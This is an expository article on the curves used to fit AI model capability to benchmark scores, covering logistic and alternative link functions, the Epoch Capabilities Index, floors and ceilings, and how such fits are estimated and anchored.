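# Functional Forms for Fitting AI Capability to Benchmark Performance

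## What is fitted: benchmark scores and underlying capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI models and track progress over time. Most benchmarks yield a percentage, such as the share of mathematics problems a model solves. To explain a model's scores across benchmarks, analysts assign it a number called capability, which represents its underlying ability. Unlike a percentage, capability has no obvious upper limit, and nobody observes it directly. Converting scores to capability, or capability to scores, requires assuming a curve that relates the two. The functional form is the family of curves assumed before fitting, such as straight lines or S-shaped curves.

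The assumed relationship between score and capability matters most near the ends of the scale. If it is a straight line, the gap between two models that score 95% and 99% on the same benchmark represents the same difference in capability as any other four-point gap. If it is a logistic curve, the S-shaped default in this field, the gap represents about ten times the difference in capability between 50% and 54%. If a few percent of the questions have wrong answers in the key, the gap may reflect little besides luck.

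Models now pass through the middle of most benchmarks quickly, so this is common. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that bad and extremely bad models both score 0%, while good and extremely good models both score 100%. Models with different capabilities can also tie at scores well below 100%. In figures that Epoch AI published from an earlier fit, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B both scored 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Because of their scores on other benchmarks, their estimated capabilities still differed by about 6 points, on a scale where 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5.

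Analysts use these curves in two directions. Some estimate capability from scores to rank models or measure the rate of progress. Others predict scores from capability, or from a stand-in such as training compute or release date. The same curve can predict scores well but estimate capability poorly. Near 99% on a logistic curve, a large error in capability barely changes the predicted score, but a small error in the score changes the capability estimate about 25 times as much as the same error would at 50%.

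### The equation

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wrote the relation in one line:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the capability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, on the same scale as capability. The slope, α_b, sets how fast the score rises with capability. The link function, σ, converts the gap between capability and difficulty into an expected score. Here σ is the logistic curve, so a model whose capability equals D_b has an expected score of 50%. Many papers call this curve "the sigmoid", though that word covers any S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends.

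One more unit of capability raises a score s by roughly α·s(1 − s), where α is the slope. With a slope of 0.2, the gain is 5 percentage points near a score of 50% and 0.2 percentage points near 99%.

Ho and colleagues tie the slope to the spread of difficulty among a benchmark's tasks. In a simplified case, each question has a threshold, and a model answers correctly once its capability passes that threshold. The score is then the share of thresholds the model has passed, so it rises faster with capability when the thresholds are closer together.

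Ho and colleagues suppose that a score rises roughly in line with capability, except where the benchmark is so hard that the model gets 0% or so easy that it gets 100%. They expect fairly smooth transitions between these regions, so they approximate the relationship with a sigmoid. They add that scores plotted against training compute or time also look roughly S-shaped. These reasons support an S-shaped curve, but not the logistic curve in particular. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which they also tried, matches their first assumption more closely. Real benchmarks also depart from the 0% and 100% limits, because random guessing earns about 25% on four-option questions and faulty questions can keep the best models below 100%. Ho and colleagues mention both problems, but their equation has no term for either.

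### Two models and two benchmarks

The table shows two models' scores on two sets of hard mathematics problems, as published by Epoch AI. Epoch fixes its scale by assigning these models capabilities of 130 and 150. We calculated the slopes and difficulties from these four scores alone.

| Benchmark | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 (C = 130) | GPT-5, medium setting (C = 150) | Slope α | Difficulty D |
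|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS Mock AIME | 7% | 87% | 0.224 | 141.5 |
| FrontierMath | 1% | 25% | 0.175 | 156.3 |

Inverting the logistic curve gives ln(s/(1 − s)) = α(C − D). For OTIS Mock AIME, the left side is −2.59 at a score of 7% (C = 130) and 1.90 at 87% (C = 150). It rises by 4.49 over 20 points of capability, so the slope α is 4.49/20 = 0.224 and the difficulty D is 150 − 1.90/0.224 = 141.5. The same calculation applies to FrontierMath.

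Now add OpenAI's o3 at its high setting, which scored 84% on OTIS Mock AIME and 10% on FrontierMath. The first score implies a capability of 148.9 and the second 143.7. A single number has to compromise between them, and Epoch's own fit, which used many more models and benchmarks, put o3 at 144.25. In the other direction, a capability of 144.25 predicts 65% on OTIS Mock AIME and 11% on FrontierMath. The FrontierMath prediction is close, while the other is 19 points too low. (Curves through two points are much cruder than Epoch's.)

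The difficulty estimate for FrontierMath in this example is uncertain. Neither model scores near 50%, so 156.3 is an extrapolation along an assumed curve, and a straight line through the same two scores would reach 50% only at about 171. OTIS Mock AIME has one score on each side of 50%, and a straight line there gives 140.8, almost the same as the logistic curve. Ho and colleagues had a similar problem with the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on them, so most of the scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve, and the researchers think their fit likely overestimates the difficulty of those benchmarks somewhat.

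### The Rosetta Stone data

The method requires some models to have been evaluated on both an easy benchmark and a hard one. Their scores show how far apart the two benchmarks are in difficulty, so an analyst can compare a model tested only on the easy one with a model tested only on the hard one. Ho and colleagues call this "stitching" benchmarks together, and the Rosetta Stone in their title refers to the resulting common scale.

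Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, all from Epoch AI's collection. Testing every model on every benchmark would give 6,802 scores, so about 80% are missing. To keep the overlap high, they dropped every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. When they relaxed this rule, the estimates stayed similar, but more models had implausibly high or low estimated capabilities.

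The scores were produced in different ways. Epoch used a consistent setup for the evaluations it ran itself, which include FrontierMath, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and SWE-bench Verified (bugs from real software projects). The rest came from outside sources, which often used different scaffolds (the software and prompts around a model), and these differences will cause some of the scatter around any fitted curve. A few benchmarks report something other than the share of correct answers. Balrog, a set of games, reports average progress, and a creative-writing benchmark reports a mean rubric score. The equation treats all the scores as numbers between 0 and 1.

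The main analysis covers only data from 2023 onward because few earlier models have enough scores. Adding about 100 earlier scores lowered the measured rate of improvement of the best models from 0.55 to 0.42 capability units a year. The capability estimates don't use release dates or training compute, so the trend over time depends on the scores and the assumed curve.

The fit also assumes that one number can describe a model, which the paper acknowledges is false but adopts for simplicity. The assumption works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions account for 81% of the variance on average. The errors have a pattern, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its predicted score on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models fell short on GeoBench, a multimodal benchmark where Gemini models did better than predicted. No choice of link function can fix such errors,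 because the curve gives any two models with the same capability the same expected score on a given benchmark.

### Single questions and whole benchmarks

The equation comes from item response theory, which psychometricians developed for educational tests. There it gives the probability that a test-taker answers a single question correctly, based on the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. Richer versions also include the question's discrimination (the psychometric name for slope) and how easy the answer is to guess. The theory assumes that, once ability is known, success on one question carries no information about success on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) recommends the theory for AI benchmarks but warns that this assumption can be a problem for some of them.

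Fitting difficulty and ability as separate quantities is an improvement over raw percentages. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) argues against judging a question's difficulty by its failure rate, because that rate depends on which models took the test. A question that only weak models have tried will look harder than it is. The paper instead estimated the difficulty of individual questions in 25 benchmarks by fitting abilities and difficulties together.

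This takes far more data than Ho and colleagues had. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) collected answers from up to 192 models to 5,067 questions in eight safety benchmarks and scored each answer 0 or 1. The 169 models with complete answers alone account for more than 850,000 results. Ho and colleagues used whole-benchmark averages because they wanted a wide range of tasks and difficulties, and many benchmarks have no public question-level results. MMLU, with roughly 16,000 questions, contributes one number per model to their data.

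Averaging a model's answers into one score loses information. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that AI evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, notes that two models with equal accuracy can get different ability estimates under item response theory if their mistakes fall on questions with different discrimination. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reports three pairs of benchmarks whose overall scores move together, even though estimating a separate ability for each benchmark predicts answers to individual questions better than estimating one shared ability. Averaging also makes the weighting of benchmarks arbitrary. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its influence on the fit, with no change in the underlying answers.

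Even if every question follows a logistic curve exactly, the average over questions generally does not. For example, if half of a benchmark's questions were easy and half were extremely hard, its score would climb to about 50%, stay there over a long range of capability, and then climb again. No single logistic curve has that shape. So the logistic curve's success on single questions only weakly supports using it on whole benchmarks.

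### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies the method to continuously updated data in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The logistic equation is the same as in the paper, but the fitting has changed. On November 4, 2026, Emilia Álvarez and Epoch AI's Alexander Barry presented a Bayesian version, which produces a range of plausible values for each model and each benchmark. A model's published ECI is the mean of its plausible values, with a 90% interval around it.

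The scale's zero and unit are set by convention. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores the same, as does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 1.81 and GPT-5 (high) at 2.65. The ECI uses two models as anchors instead. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Epoch fits everything on a raw scale, then shifts and stretches the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sits at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One unit on Ho and colleagues' scale is thus worth roughly 24 ECI points. Because the anchors' scores are fixed, they have no uncertainty, and the interval for any other model describes its position relative to them.

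A model needs at least four benchmark scores to enter the index, as in the paper, but the current rule also requires four of them to lie between 10% and 90% after normalization. Epoch AI explains on the index's page that scores near 0% or 100% carry little information about which model is better. A model that qualifies keeps all its scores, including the extreme ones.

ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, have the same difficulty in the index, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 more on WeirdML. By the same equation, going from 95% to 99% takes about 8 points on ARC-AGI and 21 on WeirdML. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, the gain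 from 95% to 99% takes about seven months on ARC-AGI and a year and a half on WeirdML. If ARC-AGI scores instead followed a straight line as steep as the middle of its logistic curve, the gain would take about three weeks.

Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which show some of what a single number leaves out. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the general index at 166 and scored 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software engineering was behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives every test-taker four abilities. It includes human test-takers, and some benchmarks that are trivial for people are hard for AI models, so no single order of difficulty fits both.

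## The candidate curves

The common curves all map a capability C to an expected score, and most have only two parameters per benchmark, location and steepness. They are hard to tell apart at scores between about 25% and 75%, but near 0% and 100% they imply very different capabilities for the same score.

### The logistic curve and the clipped line

- Logistic curve: score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))
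- Clipped line: score = clip(α(C − D), [0, 1])

The clip function turns any value below 0 into 0 and any value above 1 into 1. Ho and colleagues use D and α in both formulas, but with different meanings. A model with C = D scores 50% on the logistic curve and 0% on the clipped line, which reaches 50% at D + 1/(2α) and 100% at D + 1/α. The steepest slope is α/4 on the logistic curve and α on the clipped line.

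The two sets of difficulties therefore can't be compared directly. Even within a single clipped-line fit, D doesn't reliably show which benchmark is harder. Suppose benchmark A has D = 0 and α = 0.25, and benchmark B has D = 1 and α = 1. B has the higher D, but a model needs a capability of 2 to score 50% on A and only 1.5 to score 50% on B. Adding 1/(2α) to each benchmark's clipped-line D gives the capability needed to score 50%, which corresponds to the logistic D if both fits use the same anchors for the scale.

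A fair comparison of the shapes is between a logistic curve with D = 0 and α = 1 and its tangent line at the midpoint, which has a slope of 0.25 and a difficulty of −2.

| Capability | −4 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve | 2% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| Clipped line | 0% | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 100% |

The line reaches 100% at the capability level where the logistic curve gives 88%. The two are close in the middle of the range, where going from 27% to 50% takes 0.99 units of capability on the logistic curve and 0.92 on the line. Going from 95% to 99% takes 1.65 units on the logistic curve, about ten times the 0.16 units it takes on the line.

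Near the top of the logistic curve, each extra unit of capability (with α = 1) divides the error rate by about 2.7. The error rate never reaches zero, so inverting the formula at an expected score of exactly 100% gives infinite capability. On the clipped line, every capability from D + 1/α upward gives a score of 100%, so that score only sets a lower bound on capability.

A model can score 100% on a benchmark even if its expected score is lower, because the benchmark has a limited number of questions. If the answers are independent, a model with an expected score of 99% gets all of 100 questions right 37% of the time, and one with an expected score of 97% does so about 5% of the time. A perfect score on 100 questions therefore suggests an expected score above roughly 97%, which means a capability of at least 3.5 on the logistic curve above and at least 1.9 on the line.

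The clipped line has the opposite problem with a score just below 100%. Taken literally, it gives a model past the upper corner no chance of a wrong answer, so a single wrong answer on an easy benchmark would place the model below that corner, which seems too strong a conclusion to draw from one stray error.

### Where the shape comes from

Both curves follow from assumptions about the difficulty of a benchmark's questions. In Ho and colleagues' simplified case of sharp thresholds, the score at capability C is the share of questions with difficulty at or below C, so the benchmark's curve is the cumulative distribution of its question difficulties.

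Now suppose the difficulties are uniform between D and D + 1/α, so that equal stretches of that range contain equal shares of the questions. A model with capability C below D passes none, and one above D + 1/α passes all. In between, the model passes the questions with difficulties from D to C, which make up a fraction α(C − D) of the total, so the curve is the clipped line. With 100 questions spaced 0.04 units apart, for example, each 0.04 units of capability adds one percentage point until the score reaches 100%.

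If the difficulties instead follow a logistic distribution centered on D, which is bell-shaped with somewhat heavier tails than the normal distribution, the same argument gives the logistic curve exactly. The standard deviation of the difficulties is 1.81/α, so a steeper slope means the questions are closer in difficulty. ARC-AGI and WeirdML, the two benchmarks with equal difficulty in the Epoch Capabilities Index, have slopes of 0.21 and 0.08, which would mean standard deviations of about 9 and 23 points.

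Real questions don't have such sharp thresholds. A model may get a question right on some attempts and wrong on others, so give each question a logistic curve of its own with slope a. If the difficulties are uniform over a range of width w starting at D, averaging the questions' curves gives

score = [ln(1 + e^(a(C − D))) − ln(1 + e^(a(C − D − w)))] / (a·w)

This is a clipped line with rounded corners. As a grows, the corners sharpen and the curve approaches the clipped line with slope 1/w. As w shrinks to zero, the questions become equally hard and the curve approaches the logistic curve with slope a. With a = 5 and w = 4, the score at the upper corner is 97%, and going from 95% to 99% takes 0.41 units, compared with 0.16 for the clipped line and 1.65 for a logistic curve with slope 1.

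The rounded line arguably fits Ho and colleagues' reasons for choosing a sigmoid better than the logistic curve does, but it needs one more parameter per benchmark. How it approaches 100% depends on a, the steepness of single questions, and a is hard to estimate from scores in the middle of the range.

A different argument for the logistic curve comes from *EdgeBench* (2026), a study by ByteDance's Seed group of how AI agents improve while they work on a task for 12 hours or more. *EdgeBench* models a task as a network of small units of score in which each solved unit makes others easier to solve, as when a working program makes later debugging possible. If this help spreads evenly through the network, the rate of progress is proportional to y(1 − y), where y is the share already solved, and this produces a logistic curve. The horizontal axis is the logarithm of working time, because *EdgeBench*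 assumes each step in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching an agent must do.

The derivation covers one task. For the average over many tasks to also be logistic, *EdgeBench* requires the tasks to have nearly the same midpoint and slope. These conditions are demanding, and most benchmarks mix easy and hard questions on purpose. If the midpoints are widely scattered, the average is generally still a smooth S-curve, but not necessarily a logistic one. Within a task, bottlenecks and chains of prerequisites can produce long plateaus or several climbs.

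### Floors and ceilings

Random guessing keeps scores above 0% and faulty questions keep them below 100%, and the same simple repair covers both. In terms of difficulties, a lucky guess is like a question that every model passes, and a faulty question is like one that no model passes. Adding a floor F and a ceiling U gives

score = F + (U − F) · σ(α(C − D))

where σ is the logistic curve. D now marks the point halfway between floor and ceiling, as Ho and colleagues note. With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%, that is a score of 62.5%.

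Analysts can set the floor in advance or fit it to the data. The simplest choice is the score expected from blind guessing, such as 25% for four options. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) measured the floor for some benchmarks by averaging the scores of ten very small models. They got 29% on ARC-Easy and 21.5% on ARC-Challenge, two sets of science questions that mostly have four options. They then rescaled each score to (score − floor)/(1 − floor), so that chance performance became 0 and perfect performance stayed at 1. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) builds an equivalent rescaling into its logistic fits, with an adjustable floor and a ceiling fixed at 100%.

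The floor matters most for weak models. A score of 30% on four-option questions is only 0.85 units below the midpoint on a plain logistic curve with α = 1. With a floor of 25%, the same score rescales to 6.7%, which is 2.6 units below the midpoint. A guessing model can easily score 24%, which is below the floor and so has no corresponding capability.

Ceilings have the same effect at the top of the score range. At a score of 95%, lowering the ceiling from 100% to 96% raises the implied capability from 2.9 to 4.6 units above D, again with α = 1. The estimated capability of the best models therefore depends heavily on whether the last few percent of a benchmark's questions are hard or broken. Scores alone are often not enough to tell which, because a ceiling and a few very hard questions produce similar scores until some model exceeds the supposed ceiling.

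Krajewski and colleagues tried fitting the ceiling on twelve benchmarks. For seven, the fitted ceiling was 100%. For three (PIQA, HellaSwag and LAMBADA), it was between 90% and 95%, which they found meaningful. It was 78% for WinoGrande and 51% for WebQS, which they considered unlikely to be correct. All the models in the fit scored far below 100% on both, so the ceiling was an extrapolation. They recommend checking a fitted ceiling against the number of ambiguous or mislabeled questions.

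*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the scores attainable at a given amount of training compute using a logistic curve with a fitted floor and height. It requires the slope to be zero or positive, the floor to lie between 0 and 1, and the height to be at most 1 minus the floor, so the curve never falls as compute rises and stays between 0% and 100%.

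Some benchmarks are so hard that every small model gets about the same score. For this case van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, use what they call the floored sigmoid law:

score = max(F, L + (A − L) · σ(β₁S + β₂H + β₃))

S is the logarithm of a model's training compute or size. H is the hint level, or how much help the model gets, such as how much of a worked solution appears in its prompt. A is the ceiling. Of the two lower limits, L is where the S-curve would level off and F is a hard floor. The score stays exactly at F until the S-curve climbs past it, then follows the S-curve. With an ordinary floor, the score would instead rise slightly well before the takeoff. The law has six parameters, and setting A to 1 and both lower limits to 0 turns it back into the plain logistic curve.

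A ceiling can also represent a model's careless errors rather than faults in the benchmark. METR (2026), which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, fits each model's success rate as a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, measured as the time a skilled person would need. In one variant, METR multiplied the curve by 0.995, so that even the easiest task has a 1 in 200 chance of failure. Research on how often people fail at trivial tasks inspired the number, though METR says it did not consider the exact value carefully.

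### Thinner and thicker tails

METR tried the ceiling because the logistic curve has thin tails: it gives extremely confident predictions of success on very short tasks, and models do sometimes fail those. Another remedy is a curve with different tails. Two alternatives keep the logistic curve's symmetry and its two parameters:

- Normal curve (also called probit): score = Φ(α(C − D)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution
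- Cauchy curve: score = 1/2 + arctan(α(C − D))/π

D is the 50% point in both. The slope parameter α has to be converted between curves, because the slope at the midpoint is 0.40α for the normal curve, 0.32α for the Cauchy curve and 0.25α for the logistic curve.

When the normal and Cauchy curves have the same slope at the midpoint as a logistic curve with α = 1, all three give similar scores near the midpoint but diverge farther away. Five units above the midpoint, the normal curve gives 99.9%, the logistic curve 99.3% and the Cauchy curve 92%. Far above the midpoint, each halving of the error rate requires about 0.7 more units of capability on the logistic curve and progressively less on the normal curve. On the Cauchy curve, each halving requires roughly doubling the distance from the midpoint.

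With sharp thresholds, the normal curve corresponds to a normal distribution of question difficulties. Difficulties would follow this distribution if the time a task needs were the product of many independent factors, because the logarithm of that time would then be approximately normal. *EdgeBench* mentions this explanation but does not apply it to its agents, because each step of their progress depends on the ones before. The Cauchy curve corresponds to a benchmark in which a fair number of questions are far easier or far harder than the rest.

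The Cauchy curve allows for surprising failures on easy tasks, but because it is symmetric, it also allows for surprising successes on hard ones. Five units below the midpoint, it gives an 8% chance of success, compared with 0.7% for the logistic curve. A model that sometimes fails trivial tasks doesn't necessarily have an 8% chance on very hard ones. A ceiling slightly below 100% allows for the failures without raising the chance of success on hard tasks, but it also assumes that no level of capability can eliminate those failures.

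### Asymmetric curves

All the curves so far, apart from those with a hard floor, have the same shape above and below their midpoint. The Gompertz curve rises quickly from 0% and then approaches 100% slowly:

score = exp(−e^(−α(C − D)))

Here D marks a score of 37% (1/e), where the curve is steepest. The 50% point is at D + 0.37/α.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, derive this shape from the way errors accumulate over a long answer. Language models write text in small pieces called tokens. Suppose an answer takes T tokens, all of them must be right, and the errors are independent. If each token is right with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p^T. The training loss ℓ, once its irreducible part is removed, is roughly −ln p, so the probability becomes e^(−ℓT). Loss falls as a power of training compute X, say ℓ = A·X^(−k). Substituting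 gives

score = exp(−A·T·X^(−k))

If we treat ln X as capability, this is a Gompertz curve with slope k and difficulty ln(A·T)/k. Longer answers shift the curve to the right without changing its shape.

An answer of 100 steps shows the asymmetry. If the error rate per step falls from 10% to 1%, then 0.1%, then 0.01%, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from almost zero to 37%, then 90%, then 99%. From there, each further tenfold cut in the benchmark's error rate requires the same increase in capability, as on the logistic curve. Fogelson and colleagues call this "nines of reliability" and estimate that, under a standard scaling law, halving the error rate takes about 90 times the training compute.

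The independence assumption is a simplification, because models can notice and correct their own mistakes, and many wrong tokens are harmless. A benchmark also contains answers of different lengths, and an average of Gompertz curves with different difficulties is not a Gompertz curve. Krajewski and colleagues reached the same formula without the theory. They wanted a simple curve that bends upward at low compute and downward at high compute, as their scores on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag did, so they modeled the negative logarithm of accuracy as a power law in compute.

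The name Weibull covers two opposite shapes in this literature. METR tried a Weibull survival curve, which treats failure during a task like a death:

success rate = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

Here t is the task's length, λ sets the length of task a model can complete and κ sets the steepness. With κ = 1, the risk of failing is the same in every minute, so doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, from 80% to 64% for example. With κ below 1, that risk falls as the task goes on. Plotted against the logarithm of task length, the success rate follows the Gompertz curve again, with ln λ as capability and ln t as difficulty.

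In *EdgeBench*, t is the time an agent has spent working, and the Weibull curve is score = 1 − exp(−(t/λ)^β). On a logarithmic time axis, this is the mirror image of the Gompertz curve. It starts slowly, finishes fast, and is steepest at a score of 63%. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is a Weibull curve in k with β = 1. *EdgeBench* rejects repeated independent attempts as an explanation for its agents' scores because continuous work beat independent restarts on the same total budget.

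The Gompertz curve implies a long tail of hard questions, while the mirrored Weibull curve implies a long tail of easy ones, with the hardest questions bunched together.

The table shows how much capability must increase under each two-parameter curve to produce each of three gains in score. All the curves have a slope of 25 percentage points per unit of capability where they pass through 50%.

| Curve | 1% to 5% | 27% to 50% | 95% to 99% |
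|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped line | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Normal | 1.09 | 0.98 | 1.09 |
| Logistic | 1.65 | 0.99 | 1.65 |
| Cauchy | 32.5 | 1.12 | 32.5 |
| Gompertz | 0.60 | 0.88 | 2.26 |
| Weibull (mirrored Gompertz) | 2.26 | 1.09 | 0.60 |

The largest value in the middle column is about a quarter larger than the smallest, but in the last column it is 200 times the smallest. Scores from the middle of the range are therefore little help in identifying the right curve, while estimates near the ends depend heavily on which curve is used. *EdgeBench* fitted logistic, normal, Gompertz and Weibull curves, each with an adjustable ceiling, and found similar typical errors, between 0.390 and 0.404 percentage points. A straight line in log time had an error of 0.717. The paper concludes that the S-shaped curves can't be distinguished by fit and chooses the logistic one for its mechanism.

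### Broken power laws

Some benchmarks improve slowly over a range of training compute and then faster, or the reverse. A broken power law allows for such a change. On logarithmic axes a power law is a straight line, and a broken power law is a chain of straight segments with smooth joints. Krajewski and colleagues tested a version with one break, taken from earlier work by Caballero and colleagues:

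score = a + b·X^(−c₀) · (1 + (X/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

X is training compute. The break is at d, and f sets how gradual it is. The gap between the score and a scales as X^(−c₀) well below the break and as X^(−(c₀ + c₁)) well above it. If c₀ + c₁ is positive, the score approaches a as compute grows, and b sets the size and direction of the remaining gap.

The formula has six parameters, so it can follow many shapes that a logistic curve can't. It makes no particular assumption about the questions and doesn't keep scores between 0% and 100%. With the coefficients that Krajewski and colleagues published, the curve for GSM8K approaches a final score of 152%, and the curve for LBPP, a programming benchmark, grows without limit. In eleven of the twelve fits, the estimated break lies at more than six times the compute of the largest model in the data, so no one observed the break itself. The curves may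 still describe the data well within the observed range, but the individual parameters mean little.

### Curves with no fixed shape

Isotonic regression is the least committal approach. It assumes only that a more capable model doesn't have a lower expected score, and finds the best-fitting curve under that condition. A standard method goes through the scores in order of capability and averages neighbors that are in the wrong order. For example, scores of 20%, 40%, 30% and 70% become 20%, 35%, 35% and 70%.

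The result is usually an irregular staircase, flat wherever the data contradict the expected order. It can reach exactly 0% or 100% if the scores do. It gives no guidance beyond the last data point. Zhang and colleagues used an even simpler staircase as one of their comparison curves, dividing compute into bins and fitting a constant score in each.

A monotone spline is the smooth counterpart. It joins short polynomial pieces at points called knots, so that the curve never changes direction. METR tried one with 15 knots alongside isotonic regression. On its own, a spline does not necessarily level off at 0% or 100%. Zhang and colleagues solved this by putting the spline inside the logistic function, in place of the straight line α(C − D). The logistic function keeps the score between 0% and 100%, and the spline lets the curve bend to fit the data. When the spline is straight, the result is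 an ordinary logistic curve.

In an earlier note on the limits of its time-horizon measure, METR (2026) said that a monotone spline of this kind would be better than its logistic fit. It kept the logistic partly because it had too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters. It also wanted a method that readers could easily understand and that ran quickly, since computing its results takes about 300,000 fits.

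Flexible curves work best when the horizontal axis is a measured quantity, such as compute or task length. If capability is unknown and each benchmark's curve can take any shape, stretching part of the capability scale and adjusting the curves to match doesn't change any predicted score. The data then determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

### Parameter counts and uses

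The counts below are per fitted curve. In Ho and colleagues' equation each benchmark has its own curve, and in METR's each model does.

| Curve | Parameters | Suitable uses |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 2 | Default for sparse data with most scores away from 0% and 100% |
| Clipped line | 2 | Questions that cover a range of difficulty evenly; testing whether a result depends on the logistic curve's tails |
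| Clipped line with rounded corners | 3 | The same kind of benchmark, with enough scores near the corners to fit them |
| Logistic with floor | 2 with a known chance rate, 3 with a fitted one | Multiple-choice questions |
| Logistic with floor and ceiling | Up to 4 | Benchmarks with known faulty questions and models close to the ceiling |
| Floored sigmoid | 5, plus 1 for hints | Hard benchmarks on which all small models score about the same |
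| Normal | 2 | Difficulty that combines many independent factors; close to the logistic curve in the middle |
| Cauchy | 2 | Testing how much occasional failures on very easy tasks affect a fit |
| Gompertz, or Weibull survival in task length | 2 | Long answers or tasks in which every step must succeed |
| Weibull in working time | 2 | Repeated independent attempts |
| Broken power law with one break | 6 | Describing many training runs within the observed range |
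| Monotone spline | Roughly one per knot | Large datasets with a measured horizontal axis |
| Isotonic regression | Up to one per distinct position on the axis | Checking the shape of another curve, without extrapolation |

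## Fitting a curve to benchmark scores

To fit the logistic equation, an analyst looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that predict scores closest to the observed ones. The analyst has to estimate them all together, because a model's estimated capability depends on how hard its benchmarks were, and a benchmark's estimated difficulty depends on which models were tested on it.

Ho and colleagues started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. With C = D, the logistic curve gives 50%, so the starting prediction was 50% for every model on every benchmark. A least-squares routine from SciPy, a scientific software library, then adjusted the numbers to make this total as small as possible:

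sum of (observed score − predicted score)² + penalty

The penalty, known as L2 regularization, grows with the squares of the parameters and discourages extreme values. Its strength was 0.1, though the paper doesn't specify which parameters it covers. The fit takes several seconds at most.

The slopes do not affect the predictions at the start, because each slope multiplies a gap C − D and every gap is zero. The first step is therefore roughly a straight-line fit. The curve rises by 25 percentage points per unit near its midpoint, so on that line a score of 75% corresponds to a gap of 1 and a score of 25% to a gap of −1. The slopes begin to affect the predictions once the capabilities and difficulties have spread out, and the routine then adjusts all three until no small change reduces the total.

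### Fixing the scale

The scores leave the scale's zero and unit open, as the table shows for two models and WinoGrande, Ho and colleagues' anchor benchmark.

| Scale | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 (high) | WinoGrande difficulty | WinoGrande slope | Predicted WinoGrande scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.81 | 2.65 | 0 | 1 | 86% and 93% |
| Shifted by 10 | 11.81 | 12.65 | 10 | 1 | 86% and 93% |
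| Stretched 20 times | 36.2 | 53.0 | 0 | 0.05 | 86% and 93% |

Shifting and stretching the other benchmarks in the same way leaves their predicted scores unchanged too. Multiplying everything by −1 also preserves the predictions, but it reverses the scale, so better models have lower capability values and the slopes are negative.

The 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes make 255 parameters. Fixing WinoGrande's difficulty and slope sets the zero point and unit of the capability scale and leaves 253 free parameters. The clipped line has the same number. The 1,324 scores amount to about five per free parameter and seven per model.

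Without a penalty, the choice of anchor only relabels the scale. Ho and colleagues tried other anchors and found very small changes in the estimates. Any change that remains after conversion to common units must come from the penalty or from the search stopping in a different place. The penalty's effect depends on the units. Squared capabilities are 400 times as large on the stretched scale as on the published one, so a penalty strength of 0.1 has a very different effect there.

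Two fixed numbers are enough only if the data connect all the models and benchmarks. If one group of models took one set of benchmarks and another group took an entirely different set, each group would have its own zero and unit, and the anchor would fix the scale for only one group. A penalty could hide the problem by placing both groups near zero.

Epoch AI's current fit requires the benchmark difficulties to sum to zero and the slopes to have a geometric mean of 1, instead of singling out one benchmark. It converts the results to the familiar scale afterward. Each benchmark also has a third parameter for how noisy its scores are. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, a page generated from the settings of the current fit, lists 59 benchmarks (more than the 41 in Epoch's overview) and 264 models with published values, so the fit has about 440 unknowns.

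### Models of error

Least squares penalizes a miss of 9 percentage points equally at every score level. This is the natural choice if the errors are normally distributed with the same variance at every score, but that can't be quite right for scores bounded between 0% and 100%. A model with an expected score of 99% can fall far short of it but can't beat it by more than one percentage point.

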